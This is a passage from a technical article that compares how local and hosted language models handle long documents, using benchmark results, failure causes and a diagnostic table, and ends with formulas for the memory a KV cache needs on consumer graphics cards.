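| Qwen3-4B, NoLiMa | 30.6% | 10.3% | 4.0% | 13% |
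| Qwen3-4B, question answering | 85.2% | 77.0% | 75.4% | 88% |

Both models keep almost 90% of their score on the ordinary task. But Qwen3-4B loses nearly all of its score on NoLiMa, so it could do well on questions that repeat a report's wording and fail when the user and the report use different terms. The ready-meals note in the frozen-food example poses the same problem.

#### Near-identical passages

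Xiao and colleagues tested whether models could tell similar items apart in inputs of up to 128,000 tokens. They hid short questions beside unique markers, and the model had to find the right marker and answer its question. In a harder version, several markers were almost or completely identical. Another version spread the clues over separate documents.

| Model | Distinct markers | Similar markers | Clues in several documents |
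|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 16.5% | 8.3% | 11.6% |
| Qwen3-8B | 42.0% | 17.7% | 25.4% |
| Qwen3-14B | 46.5% | 21.1% | 29.3% |
| Qwen3-32B | 69.5% | 29.2% | 37.0% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking | 74.3% | 41.7% | 47.5% |

Similar markers reduced every model's score by roughly half. In a second set of results, presumably with reasoning mode off, Qwen3-32B scored only 23.0% with distinct markers. Xiao and colleagues don't report scores for the same tasks at short lengths, so the results show which kinds of material are difficult but not how much of the difficulty comes from length.

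Reasoning seems to help partly because it lets a model compare conflicting passages. Li and colleagues looked at 65 questions on which DeepSeek-V3.2 did better with reasoning. Without reasoning, the model failed to reconcile conflicting documents in 25 of them and failed to pick the most relevant document in 18.

Repetition can cause errors even in short inputs. *Frontier Language Models Struggle to Copy* (2026) tested whether frontier models could exactly reproduce sequences of up to about 4,000 tokens. Accuracy fell as the sequences grew and was especially poor when patterns kept recurring. A long table with many nearly identical rows may cause similar problems.

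### Length can hurt even when the model finds the evidence

Du, Tian and colleagues (2025), in *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval*, measured both how well models find evidence and how well they use it. They inserted unrelated essays between the facts and the question in short maths, knowledge and programming problems. In separate runs, they asked the model to repeat the facts and the question word for word. When the knowledge problems were extended to 30,000 tokens, Llama-3.1-8B repeated 970 out of 1,000 perfectly, but its accuracy in answering them was 24.2% lower than with the short versions.

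The essays might still have distracted the model, so Du and colleagues replaced them with blank space. Accuracy improved but remained well below the original level. They then masked the filler so that the model couldn't attend to it and only the distance between the facts and the question changed. The table shows the accuracy of two small models with no filler and with 30,000 masked tokens.

| Task | Llama-3.1-8B, no filler | Llama-3.1-8B, masked filler | Mistral-7B, no filler | Mistral-7B, masked filler |
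|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adding three of 50 numbers | 97.0% | 47.0% | 66.0% | 32.0% |
| School maths | 86.1% | 66.5% | 64.5% | 49.4% |
| Knowledge questions | 62.8% | 41.7% | 53.8% | 42.0% |
| Programming | 57.3% | 7.3% | 34.8% | 26.9% |

Masked tokens get no attention, so neither dilution nor distraction can explain these losses. The distance between the facts and the question is the obvious remaining cause, and Du and colleagues also suspect the uneven range of positions in training. In another version, they kept the facts and the question together by putting blank space before both, and accuracy still fell by up to 20 points for Llama and 17 for Mistral. Rotary encoding depends on relative distance, so attention to the blanks is the more likely cause here. "Length itself" may therefore be a combination of dilution and unfamiliar distances rather than a separate cause.

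The effect was smaller for the hosted models of the time. With 30,000 blank tokens, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 still added the numbers perfectly, and GPT-4o lost 7 points on school maths. The Claude results are less reliable because the published figures for adding numbers and for programming are identical at every length, which looks like a copying error.

Shortening the input also restored much of the lost accuracy. When Mistral-7B first copied out the facts and then solved the school maths problems from its copy alone, its score at 26,250 tokens rose from 35.5% to 66.7%. This method works only if the model can find the facts. Du and colleagues had made that easy by putting them in one block at the start.

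On other tasks, models fail at an earlier stage. *The Bottleneck Is Retrieval, Not Reading* (2026) extends NoLiMa to texts of up to a million characters and requires models to cite the supporting sentence as well as answer. It attributes the failures mainly to difficulty finding the evidence. This is compatible with the result from Du and colleagues, who deliberately removed the difficulty of searching. A question about a real report may involve both problems.

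#### Shorter reasoning and repeated copying

Newer models with a reasoning mode also lose accuracy on long inputs. In *Reasoning Shift* (2026), long inputs lowered scores on olympiad maths problems by 12% for Qwen3.5-27B, 9% for gpt-oss-120b, 9% for Kimi K2 Thinking and 15% for Gemini 3 Flash Preview. The models also wrote up to 74% fewer reasoning tokens on average for the same problems. The shorter reasoning may have caused some of the errors, though something else could have caused both the errors and the shorter reasoning.

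The opposite can happen when the model needs facts from the input. *Copy Less, Ground More* (2026) measures how much models copy from the input into their reasoning when they solve maths problems embedded in 64,000 tokens. Accuracy was lower when models copied more, and for most models the reasoning was also much longer. Qwen3.5-9B and Qwen3.5-35B-A3B got every answer wrong at the highest copying rates, mostly because they reached the output limit. Harder problems may lead to more copying, so the correlation doesn't prove that copying causes the errors.

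### Small errors add up

Errors compound when a question depends on several facts, just as they do when a model counts records. If a model finds each of six facts 95% of the time and its errors are independent, it finds all six only 74% of the time ($0.95^6$).

A small drop in accuracy on single facts can become a large drop on questions that combine several facts. Suppose the success rate for finding one fact falls from 99% to 95% as a document grows. A lookup test would show a four-point drop, but the success rate on a question that requires six facts would fall from 94% to 74%, assuming errors are independent. This could happen even if length had no effect on the model's reasoning.

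The 74% figure assumes that errors are independent, which they rarely are in practice. A model that misses each fact 5% of the time finds all six in 95% of documents if its mistakes all fall on the same documents, and in 70% if it never makes two mistakes on the same document. So 74% is near the low end of the range. A model whose errors cluster, for example because it misreads one table and gets six figures wrong at once, would find all six facts more often than the simple formula predicts.

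The number of items can matter more than their length. *Understanding LLM Performance Degradation in Multi-Instance Processing* (2026) gave models many separate items to process in one prompt. Adding irrelevant text to raise the average item length from 136 to 326 tokens made little difference at any number of items. But the added text was bland and clearly labelled as irrelevant, so real documents might hurt performance more.

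### Which problems have shrunk, and for whom

The position effect has shrunk the most, at least in short collections of documents. Recent models, including reasoning models, still confuse similar passages. The detailed results from NoLiMa and the masking experiment come mainly from small or older models, so they give little idea of how the best systems of late 2026 would do.

Small models are usually affected more. The clearest comparison is within the Qwen3 family, where the position gap in English is 6.8 points for the 1.7B model and 2.8 for the 32B model. Comparisons between small open models and hosted systems are harder to interpret because the models also differ in age, training and software. Larger models aren't always less affected. Qwen3.5-27B lost less on the olympiad problems than Gemini 3 Flash Preview did.

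The largest drops in scores come from artificial texts or deliberately awkward layouts. With real documents in LURCH, scores fell by less than two points on average between fairly short and fairly long texts. A large drop on a person's own documents is therefore worth investigating, because the software may be cutting off the input or quantization may have lowered the model's accuracy.

The following checks help tell the causes apart. Each changes one thing and should be run on several questions, since a single changed answer could be due to chance.

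| Symptom | Likely cause | Check |
|---|---|---|
| The model quotes the right passages but reaches the wrong conclusion | Length itself, or a question that is too hard | Ask again in a new chat with only those passages. If the answer is still wrong, the question is too hard. |
| The model replies that the document doesn't contain the answer | Weak word overlap | Reword the question with the document's own terms. |
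| The model gives last year's figure or another company's | Similar passages | Replace the competing passage with unrelated text of the same length. |
| The model finds facts in the first and last files but misses those in between | Position | Change the order of the files and repeat the question. |
| Answers suddenly get worse above a certain length | Stretched position encodings, or software that cuts off the input | Check how many tokens the software processed, then compare inputs just below and just above the original window. |
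| Answers gradually get worse with any added text | Dilution or distance | Add neutral text before the document, then between the document and the question. If only the second does harm, suspect distance. |
| The model gets most items right but rarely all of them | Compounding errors | Ask for each item separately in the full document and multiply the success rates. If the result is close to the score for the whole question, compounding explains the loss. |
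| The reasoning is unusually short, or stops at the output limit | A change in how the model reasons over long inputs | Compare the number of reasoning tokens with a short version of the same question, and raise the limit if the model reaches it. |

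## How local models score against frontier systems

The best local model with a published AA-LCR score is about eight points behind the best hosted system. Qwen3.5-27B, which has 27 billion parameters and can run on one consumer graphics card after quantization, scored 66.1% in February 2026, against 74.0% for Claude Opus 4.5. Other local models of about the same size score much lower, some below 40%. The comparison is getting old, because the best-known local model of late 2026 has no published AA-LCR score.

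### AA-LCR version 1.0

Most of the scores in the table come from model cards, the descriptions that developers publish with their models. Alibaba's Qwen team and NVIDIA each reported results for their own models, and all the LongBench v2 scores come from Qwen's cards. LM Studio's *nemotron 3*, a download page for local models, includes NVIDIA's comparison of Nemotron 3 Nano with two competitors. Dataconomy's *NVIDIA Nemotron 3 Nano 30B A3B (Reasoning)* republishes a score from Artificial Analysis.

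| Model | Parameters (active) | Released | AA-LCR 1.0 (%) | Published by | LongBench v2 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Local** | | | | | |
| Exaone 4.0 32B | 32B | July 2025 | 14.0 | Artificial Analysis | – |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking-2507 | 30B (3B) | July 2025 | 49.0 / 59.0 | Qwen / LM Studio | 44.8 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 21B (3.6B) | August 2025 | 30.7 / 34.0 | Qwen / LM Studio | 45.6 |
| Nemotron 3 Nano | 31.6B (3.2B) | December 2025 | 35.9 / 33.7 | LM Studio / Dataconomy | – |
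| Qwen3.5-27B | 27B | February 2026 | 66.1 | Qwen | 60.6 |
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 35B (3B) | February 2026 | 58.5 | Qwen | 59.0 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 9B | Early 2026 | 63.0 | Qwen | 55.2 |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 4B | Early 2026 | 57.0 | Qwen | 50.0 |
| Nemotron 3.5 Lightning | 30B (3B) | August 2026 | 52.0 | NVIDIA | – |
| **Hosted** | | | | | |
| o3 | Not public | April 2025 | 69.3 | Artificial Analysis | – |
| GPT-5 mini | Not public | August 2025 | 68.0 | Qwen | 56.8 |
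| Gemini 3 Pro | Not public | November 2025 | 70.7 | Qwen | 68.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Not public | November 2025 | 74.0 | Qwen | 64.4 |
| GPT-5.2 | Not public | December 2025 | 72.7 | Qwen | 54.5 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Not public | Mid-2026 | 73.7 | Moonshot AI | – |

All of these models came out before version 1.1 of the benchmark, so the scores should be on the same scale. The closest to the change was Lightning, which NVIDIA released a few weeks before it. However, the testers used different software. NVIDIA tested Nemotron 3 Nano with its NeMo Evaluator and a dedicated AA-LCR package. Most of Lightning's scores come from another NVIDIA program, NeMo Gym, according to a copy of the model card at the hosting company FriendliAI. Qwen's notes include settings for several other tests but not for AA-LCR.

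The source of a score can matter as much as the model. Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking-2507 scores 49.0% on Qwen's model card and 59.0% in NVIDIA's comparison. The 59.0% probably comes from a third party, because it lacks the asterisk NVIDIA puts on competitors' scores that it measured itself. Qwen3.5-9B beats this older and much larger model by 14 points if the lower score is used, but by only 4 if the higher one is. Scores for other models agree more closely. Artificial Analysis's score for Nemotron 3 Nano is only 2.2 points below NVIDIA's, and the two developers' figures for gpt-oss-120b are 50.7% and 51.0%.

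The eight-point gap between Qwen3.5-27B and Claude Opus 4.5 may also understate how much they differ. If the 16 faulty answers in version 1.0 counted against both models, Qwen3.5-27B made about 18 real mistakes per 100 questions and Opus made 10.

#### How fast local models have improved

The best local score rose by between 7 and 17 points in the seven months to February 2026. Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking-2507 scored 49.0% or 59.0% when it came out in July 2025, and Qwen3.5-27B later scored 66.1%. Measuring from Exaone's 14.0%, about half a year before Qwen3.5-27B, would overstate the progress, because Exaone had the lowest score of all the models in the launch results and better local models were already available.

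NVIDIA's Lightning scores 16 points higher than the company's Nemotron 3 Nano did eight months earlier, with about the same number of total and active parameters. Among other changes, NVIDIA trained Lightning partly by distillation, meaning that it learned to imitate a larger model, Nemotron 3 Ultra (LMSYS, 2026). Lightning still scores 6.5 points below Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, which is half a year older and also uses 3 billion parameters per token.

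Nemotron 3 Nano also shows why a local model's advertised strengths need checking. *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025), its technical report, highlights a context window of up to a million tokens and better RULER results than two competitors. In NVIDIA's comparison, Nano scores 92.9% on RULER at 256,000 tokens, compared with 89.4% for Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking-2507. But the Qwen model is 23 points ahead on AA-LCR.

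#### What LongBench v2 adds

On LongBench v2, Qwen3.5-27B scores 7.6 points below Gemini 3 Pro, the best hosted system on the model cards. The test is multiple-choice, and corrected for lucky guesses, the scores are about 47% for Qwen3.5-27B and 58% for Gemini 3 Pro.

The two benchmarks rank several models differently. Qwen3.5-27B is 6.6 points behind GPT-5.2 on AA-LCR but 6.1 points ahead of it on LongBench v2. GPT-5.2 also scores below GPT-5 mini there, a smaller and older OpenAI model, which suggests a problem with the settings more than a real weakness. The 35B-A3B model does about as well as the 4B model on AA-LCR, as if only active parameters counted, but leads it by nine points on LongBench v2. Neither benchmark alone is a good basis for choosing between these two models.

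### Version 1.1 and the newest local models

Artificial Analysis's written results for version 1.1 give scores only for the top three models, which leaves hardly anything to compare. Kimi K3 leads with 88.7%. It is an open-weight model, but even at four bits per parameter its weights would take up about 1,400 GB, more than 40 times the memory of a 32 GB graphics card.

Artificial Analysis has evidently tested at least one local model on version 1.1, because it names Google's Gemma 4 31B as one of the three cheapest to run. The written results don't include its score, so readers would need to check the chart on the results page. Dividing Qwen3.5-27B's old score by 0.84 to convert it roughly to the new scale gives about 79%, ten points below Kimi K3. That estimate could easily be off by five points.

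Qwen3.8-27B, released in August 2026, is probably the first model most people with a suitable graphics card would now consider. Qwen's model card reports no AA-LCR score or other test of long text documents, and LURCH gives no separate average for the model. Artificial Analysis' *Qwen3.8 27B* charts scores for the nearest substitutes, professional document reasoning and medical long-context reasoning, but doesn't state them in its text. Anyone who wants to use the model for contracts or reports has to test it.

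### LongBench Pro

Comparing scores across model cards mixes results from different testers. Chen, Wu and colleagues (2026) avoided this in *LongBench Pro* by running 46 models themselves, including more than a dozen small enough to run locally. The models date from 2025 or earlier.

The benchmark has 1,500 questions about real documents, with five for each combination of 25 tasks, two languages (English and Chinese) and six lengths. The lengths double from 8,000 to 256,000 tokens, give or take 20%. One task is to list every article on which two documents contradict each other. Another is to put nine shuffled parts of a story back in order, and a third is to sort eight studies by research method and give each method's share.

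Five frontier models drafted the questions, answers and solution steps, and people chose the best drafts and corrected them. An audit of 300 questions found that 97.3% of the answers were fully correct. The five drafting models took five of the top six places. They were among the strongest models of 2025 anyway, but they may have had an advantage on questions they had helped write, which would make the gap to local models look wider than it is.

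Most tasks give partial credit, so a score of 60 doesn't mean 60% of the answers are right. On the hardest group of questions, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 50.8, but its chance of getting a question completely right at least once in three attempts was only 10.7%.

| Model | Context window | Direct answer | With reasoning | With reasoning, English only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1M | – | 73.4 | 72.4 |
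| GPT-5 | 272,000 | – | 72.6 | 73.2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 1M | 56.1 | 69.9 | 71.1 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 200,000 | 51.5 | 59.7 | 60.5 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking-2507 | 256,000 | – | 59.7 | 60.1 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B-Instruct-2507 | 256,000 | 43.8 | 54.5 | 55.6 |
| Qwen3-32B | 128,000 | 40.3 | 51.1 | 52.2 |
| Qwen3-4B-Thinking-2507 | 256,000 | – | 50.1 | 49.8 |
| Ministral-3-14B | 256,000 | 40.1 | 45.8 | 47.8 |
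| gpt-oss-20b | 128,000 | – | 44.7 | 47.8 |
| Qwen3-8B | 128,000 | 33.4 | 44.3 | 44.6 |
| Qwen3-4B | 128,000 | 31.3 | 40.8 | 41.9 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 128,000 | 36.1 | 37.3 | 40.9 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 128,000 | 21.1 | 20.1 | 25.4 |

The best local model scores 13.7 points below Gemini 2.5 Pro overall. The last column is a better guide for someone who works only in English. Gemma 3 27B and gpt-oss-20b each score at least six points higher in English than in Chinese, so their overall scores understate their performance in English.

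Length made little difference to the strongest model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, which scored 74.5 at 8,000 tokens and 71.8 at 256,000. Most of the other models' scores fell as the texts grew, but the paper shows these results only in a chart, without figures. The researchers cut the middle out of texts that didn't fit a model's context window, which explains part of any decline at the longest lengths. A model with a 128,000-token window received only half of each text at the longest length.

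#### Training against size

Chen and colleagues conclude that training for long texts improves results far more than making a model several times larger. Their evidence comes mainly from comparing two generations of Qwen3. The original models handle 32,000 tokens natively and 128,000 with YaRN, while the updated "2507" models from July 2025 handle 256,000. The updated 4B model without built-in reasoning scores 45.7, slightly more than the original 8B model, and the updated 30B-A3B model beats the original 32B.

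The reasoning versions are stronger evidence that parameter count alone is not enough to predict a model's score. Qwen3-4B-Thinking-2507 scores 9.3 points higher than the original Qwen3-4B and only one point lower than the original Qwen3-32B, which is eight times its size.

But the update changed more than the handling of long texts, so better general training may account for some of the gain. The test settings also favoured the newer models, because models with a 256,000-token window could write up to 32,000 tokens of reasoning and answer, while the others were limited to 8,000.

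Among models of the same generation, larger ones score higher. In the 2507 reasoning series, the score rises from 50.1 for the 4B model to 59.7 for the 30B-A3B and 67.0 for the 235B-A22B. The 9.6-point gain from 4B to 30B is about as large as the 4B model's gain from the update. The sensible choice is therefore the largest recent model that fits, and a recent small model may be better than an old large one. A long advertised context window isn't evidence of good training. MiniMax-Text-01 accepts 4 million tokens but scores 45.0, below many models that accept 128,000.

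#### Which models benefit from reasoning

Built-in reasoning modes raised Claude Sonnet 4's score by 13.8 points and DeepSeek-V3.2's by 16.2. Chen and colleagues told models without one to think step by step, which raised Llama 3.1 405B's score by 0.6 points and lowered Llama 3.1 8B's by about one. They conclude that reasoning mainly helps models trained for it.

The table has some exceptions. Qwen3-30B-A3B-Instruct-2507 has no reasoning mode, but the instruction raised its score by 10.7 points. The 4B version gained 8.9 points, and Ministral-3-14B gained 5.7. These are newer models, and their training may have included examples of written reasoning even though their developers market them as direct-answer models. The instruction is easy to try, so it is worth testing on any recent local model, but with older ones such as Gemma 3 or Llama 3.1 it mostly adds waiting time.

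### The gap in months

The gap between local and hosted models is easier to picture as the age of the newest hosted system that a local model matches than as a difference in points.

| Measure | Local model | Hosted system with a similar score | Months between releases | Points behind the best system tested |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LongBench Pro | Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking-2507, July 2025: 59.7 | Claude 3.7 Sonnet, February 2025: 59.7 | 5 | 13.7 |
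| AA-LCR 1.0 | Qwen3.5-27B, February 2026: 66.1% | o3, April 2025: 69.3% | 10 | 7.9 |
| Intelligence Index, April 2026 | Qwen3.5-27B, February 2026: 42 | GPT-5 at medium reasoning, August 2025: 42 | 6 to 7 | 15 |

The last row comes from Artificial Analysis' *Sub-32B open weights models now offer GPT-5 level intelligence* (2026). It covers general ability, and long documents were only a small part of that.

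AA-LCR gives the most relevant estimate, about ten months, but a small error in a score would change it a lot. The best score on version 1.0 rose only 5.4 points in the eleven months between Artificial Analysis's report of o3's score and Moonshot AI's report of Kimi K3's. At that rate, each point is worth about two months, so a three-point error in Qwen3.5-27B's score would shift the estimate by half a year. LongBench Pro's estimate of five months is probably too low, because Claude 3.7 Sonnet could write only 8,000 tokens in that test and didn't see the longest texts in full, while the Qwen model had neither limit.

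The best local model at the time of its release trails frontier systems by six months to a year, an estimate that fits all three measures. The average local model is further behind. For example, Nemotron 3.5 Lightning came out 16 months after o3 and scores 17 points lower.

Qwen3.8-27B may have narrowed the gap. Willison (2026) pointed out in *Qwen 3.8 27B scores 52 on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index* that the model scored 52 on the Intelligence Index in August 2026, the same as GPT-5.6 Luna at its maximum setting. Two open-weight models, with 753 billion and 1.7 trillion parameters, scored one point higher. AA-LCR had little weight in that index, so the score is weak evidence about long documents.

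### Where the gap is widest

LongBench Pro sorts its questions into four levels of difficulty. The shares in the table are approximate and follow from the models' published averages.

| Difficulty | Share of questions | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking-2507 | Gap | Qwen3-4B-Thinking-2507 | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 32% | 84.4 | 79.6 | 4.8 | 70.5 | 13.9 |
| Moderate | 20% | 82.0 | 62.6 | 19.4 | 47.7 | 34.3 |
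| Hard | 19% | 81.0 | 52.8 | 28.3 | 41.0 | 40.0 |
| Extreme | 29% | 50.8 | 40.5 | 10.3 | 35.3 | 15.5 |

On nearly a third of the questions, the 30B-A3B model is almost as good as Gemini 2.5 Pro. About two thirds of the overall gap between them comes from the Moderate and Hard questions. Someone who tries only a few easy questions could therefore conclude that a local model is as good as a hosted one.

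However, this pattern is partly a result of how the questions were labelled. A question was labelled Hard if at most one of five mid-ranking models answered it correctly, and one of those five was the direct-answer version of the same 30B-A3B model. A question was labelled Extreme if at most one of five top models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro, answered it correctly, which lowers the top scores and narrows the gap. The labels don't affect the overall difference of 13.7 points.

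The models for which Chen and colleagues report this comparison scored 7 to 11 points lower on tasks that require the whole text than on tasks that depend on one part. The drop varies little between models, so the need for synthesis doesn't seem to separate strong models from weak ones as much as the difficulty of the particular question does.

The 44-point gap between Qwen3-30B-A3B and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview on ATLAS is much larger than any of these, perhaps partly because ATLAS includes generated puzzles.

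Small models are also weak at recalling facts. On AA-Omniscience, which tests knowledge and penalises made-up answers, Artificial Analysis gives Qwen3.5-27B −42 and Gemma 4 31B −45, compared with −10 for GPT-5 at medium reasoning. Weak recall matters less when the answer is in the document, but it can still cause errors when a question depends on outside knowledge, such as which city a museum is in or how an accounting rule works. The low scores are also a reason to test whether a local model makes up an answer when the document doesn't contain one.

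#### With reasoning turned off

The gap between local models also seems to widen when they answer directly. Design for Online's *Qwen* page, which republishes Artificial Analysis data, gives Qwen3.5-27B 55.7% on AA-LCR. The page's general index score matches the one Artificial Analysis reports for the model with reasoning off, so the 55.7% is probably a direct-answer result and can't be used to check Qwen's 66.1%.

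Design for Online reports a score of 38% for Qwen3.5-9B but doesn't state whether reasoning was on. It was probably off for both this model and the 27B model, since their instruction-following scores there are far below those on Qwen's cards. If so, the two models are 18 points apart when they answer directly, but only 3 points apart on Qwen's cards. A 9B model might then be a good substitute for a 27B one only if the user is willing to wait for it to reason.

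### Are small Qwen models tuned to benchmarks?

Most of the best-scoring local models in these tables are Alibaba's Qwen models, and some users don't believe their scores. After Qwen3.8-27B scored 52 on the index, a user of Hugging Face, a site where many developers publish downloadable models, accused Alibaba of inflating test scores for years. As evidence, the user cited Arena, a site where people vote on models' answers. Qwen3.5-27B reportedly ranks much lower there than Gemma 4 31B, despite having higher test scores. The user also found Qwen's 4B models poor at tasks as simple as listing synonyms.

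In another Hugging Face discussion, a user complained that Qwen3.8-27B reasons at its "xhigh" setting by default, which makes its scores look better but slows it down. Another said it beats Claude Opus 4.6 only on Alibaba's own benchmarks. Others disagreed, saying that Opus also ran at its maximum setting and that Qwen was excellent in their own work.

Qwen's model card compares Qwen3.8-27B with Opus on nine text benchmarks, and Qwen3.8-27B leads on five. Only two of the five are Alibaba's own tests. The model's lead on a third, SWE-bench Pro, is doubtful because Qwen corrected faulty tasks before testing its own model but used Opus's official score. The other two, IFBench and LiveCodeBench, don't involve long documents.

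The complaint about reasoning is better founded. A commenter in anana_'s discussion *Qwen3.8 27B scores 52 on Artificial Analysis* put the model's token use at 2.3 times that of GPT-5.6 Luna. On the current version of the Intelligence Index, which has harder tests, Artificial Analysis gives the model 20 at the xhigh setting, 16 at the low setting and 10 with reasoning off. The median for comparable models is 11. The model is therefore still well above the median at the low setting, but much of its advantage depends on reasoning that a home computer may take a long time to generate. One Hugging Face user with an M2 Pro reported that the model took five hours to half-finish a programming task that an older Qwen model had completed in one hour, though another user suspected that a software setting was the cause.

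Independent tests have reproduced at least some of Qwen's figures. For Qwen3.5-27B, the model card lists 85.5% on GPQA Diamond, a set of science questions, and 76.5% on IFBench, while Artificial Analysis measured 86% and 76%. But in *Question about OSWorld-Verified evaluation settings for Qwen3.5-9B*, users report a result far from the published one on a computer-operation test and suspect the settings matter. No independent AA-LCR score with reasoning on seems to be available for either model.

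Even a reproducible score can be misleading if the model trained on the test questions. LongBench Pro's questions appeared in January 2026, months after the Qwen3 models it tested, so those models can't have trained on the finished questions, although they may have seen some of the public documents. Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking-2507 still scored 15 points higher than gpt-oss-20b, close to its 18-point lead on AA-LCR according to Qwen's card. Even the 4B version scored well above Gemma 3 27B.

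This is good evidence that the Qwen3 models' results on long documents weren't just memorised answers. It doesn't show the same for the Qwen3.5 models, whose scores are the highest of the local models in the AA-LCR table. They came out about half a year after Artificial Analysis published the questions and answers, and there is no comparable test of them on questions written later. Arena votes don't rule out memorisation either, because people there mostly judge short conversations, and a model that writes dull stories can still combine figures from three annual reports correctly.

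## Fitting 100,000 tokens on consumer hardware

A four-bit file of Qwen3.8-27B takes up about 17 GB, but with a 100,000-token report in its context window, the model needs nearly 23 GB. On a graphics card with 24 GB of memory, long reasoning can use up the rest. Anyone can calculate the memory needed before downloading the file, using its size and a few numbers from the model's configuration. Two measured speeds give a rough estimate of the waiting time.

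### The memory sum

A model that runs entirely on one card needs

$$M = W + C + F + B$$

Here $W$ is the weights, $C$ is the KV cache, $F$ is the fixed-size state that hybrid models keep, and $B$ is the working buffers, which hold calculations in progress.

The size of the download is the best guide to $W$. Multiplying parameters by bits per weight can give too low a figure, because quantized files keep some weights at higher precision. RigBase's *Best home rig for Qwen3.8 Flash-Next* assumes an average of 4.89 bits per weight for Q4_K_M, a common four-bit format. At that rate, 30 billion parameters would be 18.3 GB. But the Q4_K_M file of Nemotron 3.5 Lightning, a 30-billion-parameter model, is about 25.4 GB on Hugging Face, too large to fit entirely on a 24 GB card.

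The KV cache grows with the document. Each full-attention layer divides its keys and values among several KV heads, and the total size is

$$C = A \times H \times D \times 2 \times b \times T$$

$A$ is the number of layers with full attention, $H$ is the number of KV heads in each, and $D$ is the head size, meaning how many numbers each key or value contains. The 2 stands for one key and one value. $b$ is how many bytes each number takes up, which is 2 in the usual 16-bit cache and slightly more than 1 in an 8-bit one. $T$ is the number of tokens, counting both the document and the output.

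Most model pages on Hugging Face include a config.json file, which lists $H$ as "num_key_value_heads" and $D$ as "head_dim". The file also gives the number of query heads, which is often several times larger and doesn't belong in the formula.

Mixing up units can throw off a memory estimate by several percent. File sizes are usually given in GB (a billion bytes), while software tends to report memory in MiB (1,048,576 bytes) or GiB (1,024 MiB). A "24 GB" card has 24,576 MiB. One GB is about 954 MiB, so a 17.1 GB file needs about 16,300 MiB.

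### Two models with very different caches

Nemotron 3.5 Bolt is an NVIDIA model with 74 billion parameters, 9 billion of them active. Bartlett (2026), in *Nemotron 3.5 Bolt on One RTX 3090*, read its structure from the model file. Of its 88 blocks, 40 are expert blocks, 40 are Mamba-2 layers, which keep a fixed-size state, and only eight use attention. Each of those eight has two KV heads of size 128. With a 16-bit cache and a window of 131,072 tokens, the formula gives

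$$8 \times 2 \times 128 \times 2 \times 2 \times 131{,}072 \text{ bytes} = 1{,}024 \text{ MiB}$$

The software reported a cache of exactly that size.

Bartlett compares this with a design that has attention in all 88 blocks, which would need 11,264 MiB. This comparison overstates the saving, because expert blocks store no keys or values in an ordinary transformer either. Replacing only the 40 Mamba-2 layers with attention would give 48 attention layers and a cache of 6,144 MiB. Even that cache would not fit on a 24 GB card alongside Bolt's weights.

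Qwen3.8-27B also has a mixture of layers. According to Qwen's description of the architecture, every fourth layer uses full attention, which makes 16 of 64. Each has four KV heads of size 256. (The model has 24 query heads, and someone who used that number by mistake would get a cache six times too large.)

| Design | Attention layers | KV heads | Head size | Cache per token | Cache for 131,072 tokens |
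|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bolt | 8 | 2 | 128 | 8 KiB | 1,024 MiB |
| Bolt with attention in place of Mamba-2 | 48 | 2 | 128 | 48 KiB | 6,144 MiB |
| Bolt with attention in all blocks | 88 | 2 | 128 | 88 KiB | 11,264 MiB |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 16 | 4 | 256 | 64 KiB | 8,192 MiB |
| Qwen3.8-27B with attention in all layers | 64 | 4 | 256 | 256 KiB | 32,768 MiB |

Bolt has almost three times as many parameters as Qwen3.8-27B, but its cache is an eighth of the size. A model's parameter count therefore doesn't predict how much memory a long document will take.

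The fixed state is small in both models. In *Nemotron 3*, Lockwood calculates its size for Nemotron 3 Super, which has the same 40 Mamba-2 layers as Bolt. Each layer keeps 128 × 64 × 128 numbers at four bytes each, or 4 MiB, plus about 80 KiB for recent tokens. The total for all 40 layers is 163 MiB. Bartlett measured 164.69 MiB for Bolt at both 32,768 and 131,072 tokens. A similar estimate for Qwen3.8-27B's 48 other layers gives about 144 MiB.

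### Bolt on a 24 GB card

Published advice suggests that Bolt needs more than 24 GB of memory. NVIDIA designed it to need less than 24 GB with a window of 128K (131,072) tokens, but NVIDIA's recipes start with 32 GB cards and a window half as long. Unsloth's *NVIDIA Nemotron 3.5 Bolt* estimates that the two-bit versions need at least 32 GB even with short inputs.

Bartlett tried it in November 2026 on an RTX 3090, a 24 GB card that first went on sale in 2020. The software was llama.cpp, an open-source program that many local AI apps use. NVIDIA had quantized most of the weights to about two bits, and how much accuracy that costs is a separate question. The model fitted with a 128K window:

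| Memory use (MiB) | 16-bit cache, 32K window | 16-bit cache, 128K window | 8-bit cache, 128K window |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | 20,447 | 20,447 | 20,447 |
| KV cache | 256 | 1,024 | 544 |
| Fixed state | 165 | 165 | 165 |
| Working buffers | 148 | 244 | 304 |
| Sum of the four | 21,016 | 21,880 | 21,460 |
| Measured peak | 21,402 | 22,266 | 21,848 |
| Left on the card | 3,174 | 2,310 | 2,728 |

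The measured peak is 386 to 388 MiB above the sum in all three columns. The graphics driver and other software probably use this memory, so adding about 400 MiB to the sum should give a realistic estimate on a similar system.

Windows needs a larger margin. The Stack Sentinel's *Local LLMs on 12 GB of VRAM* sets aside 0.75 GB for the desktop and NVIDIA's software. When a model needs more than the remaining VRAM, Windows moves part of it to main memory, which makes the model extremely slow. The user may see no error message and wait hours for an answer.

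Starting the model with the intended window and asking a short question is a quick way to test whether a long document will fit, without loading the document. Bartlett's memory figures come from a prompt of only 4,096 tokens, but they include the cache for the full window because llama.cpp had already reserved it.

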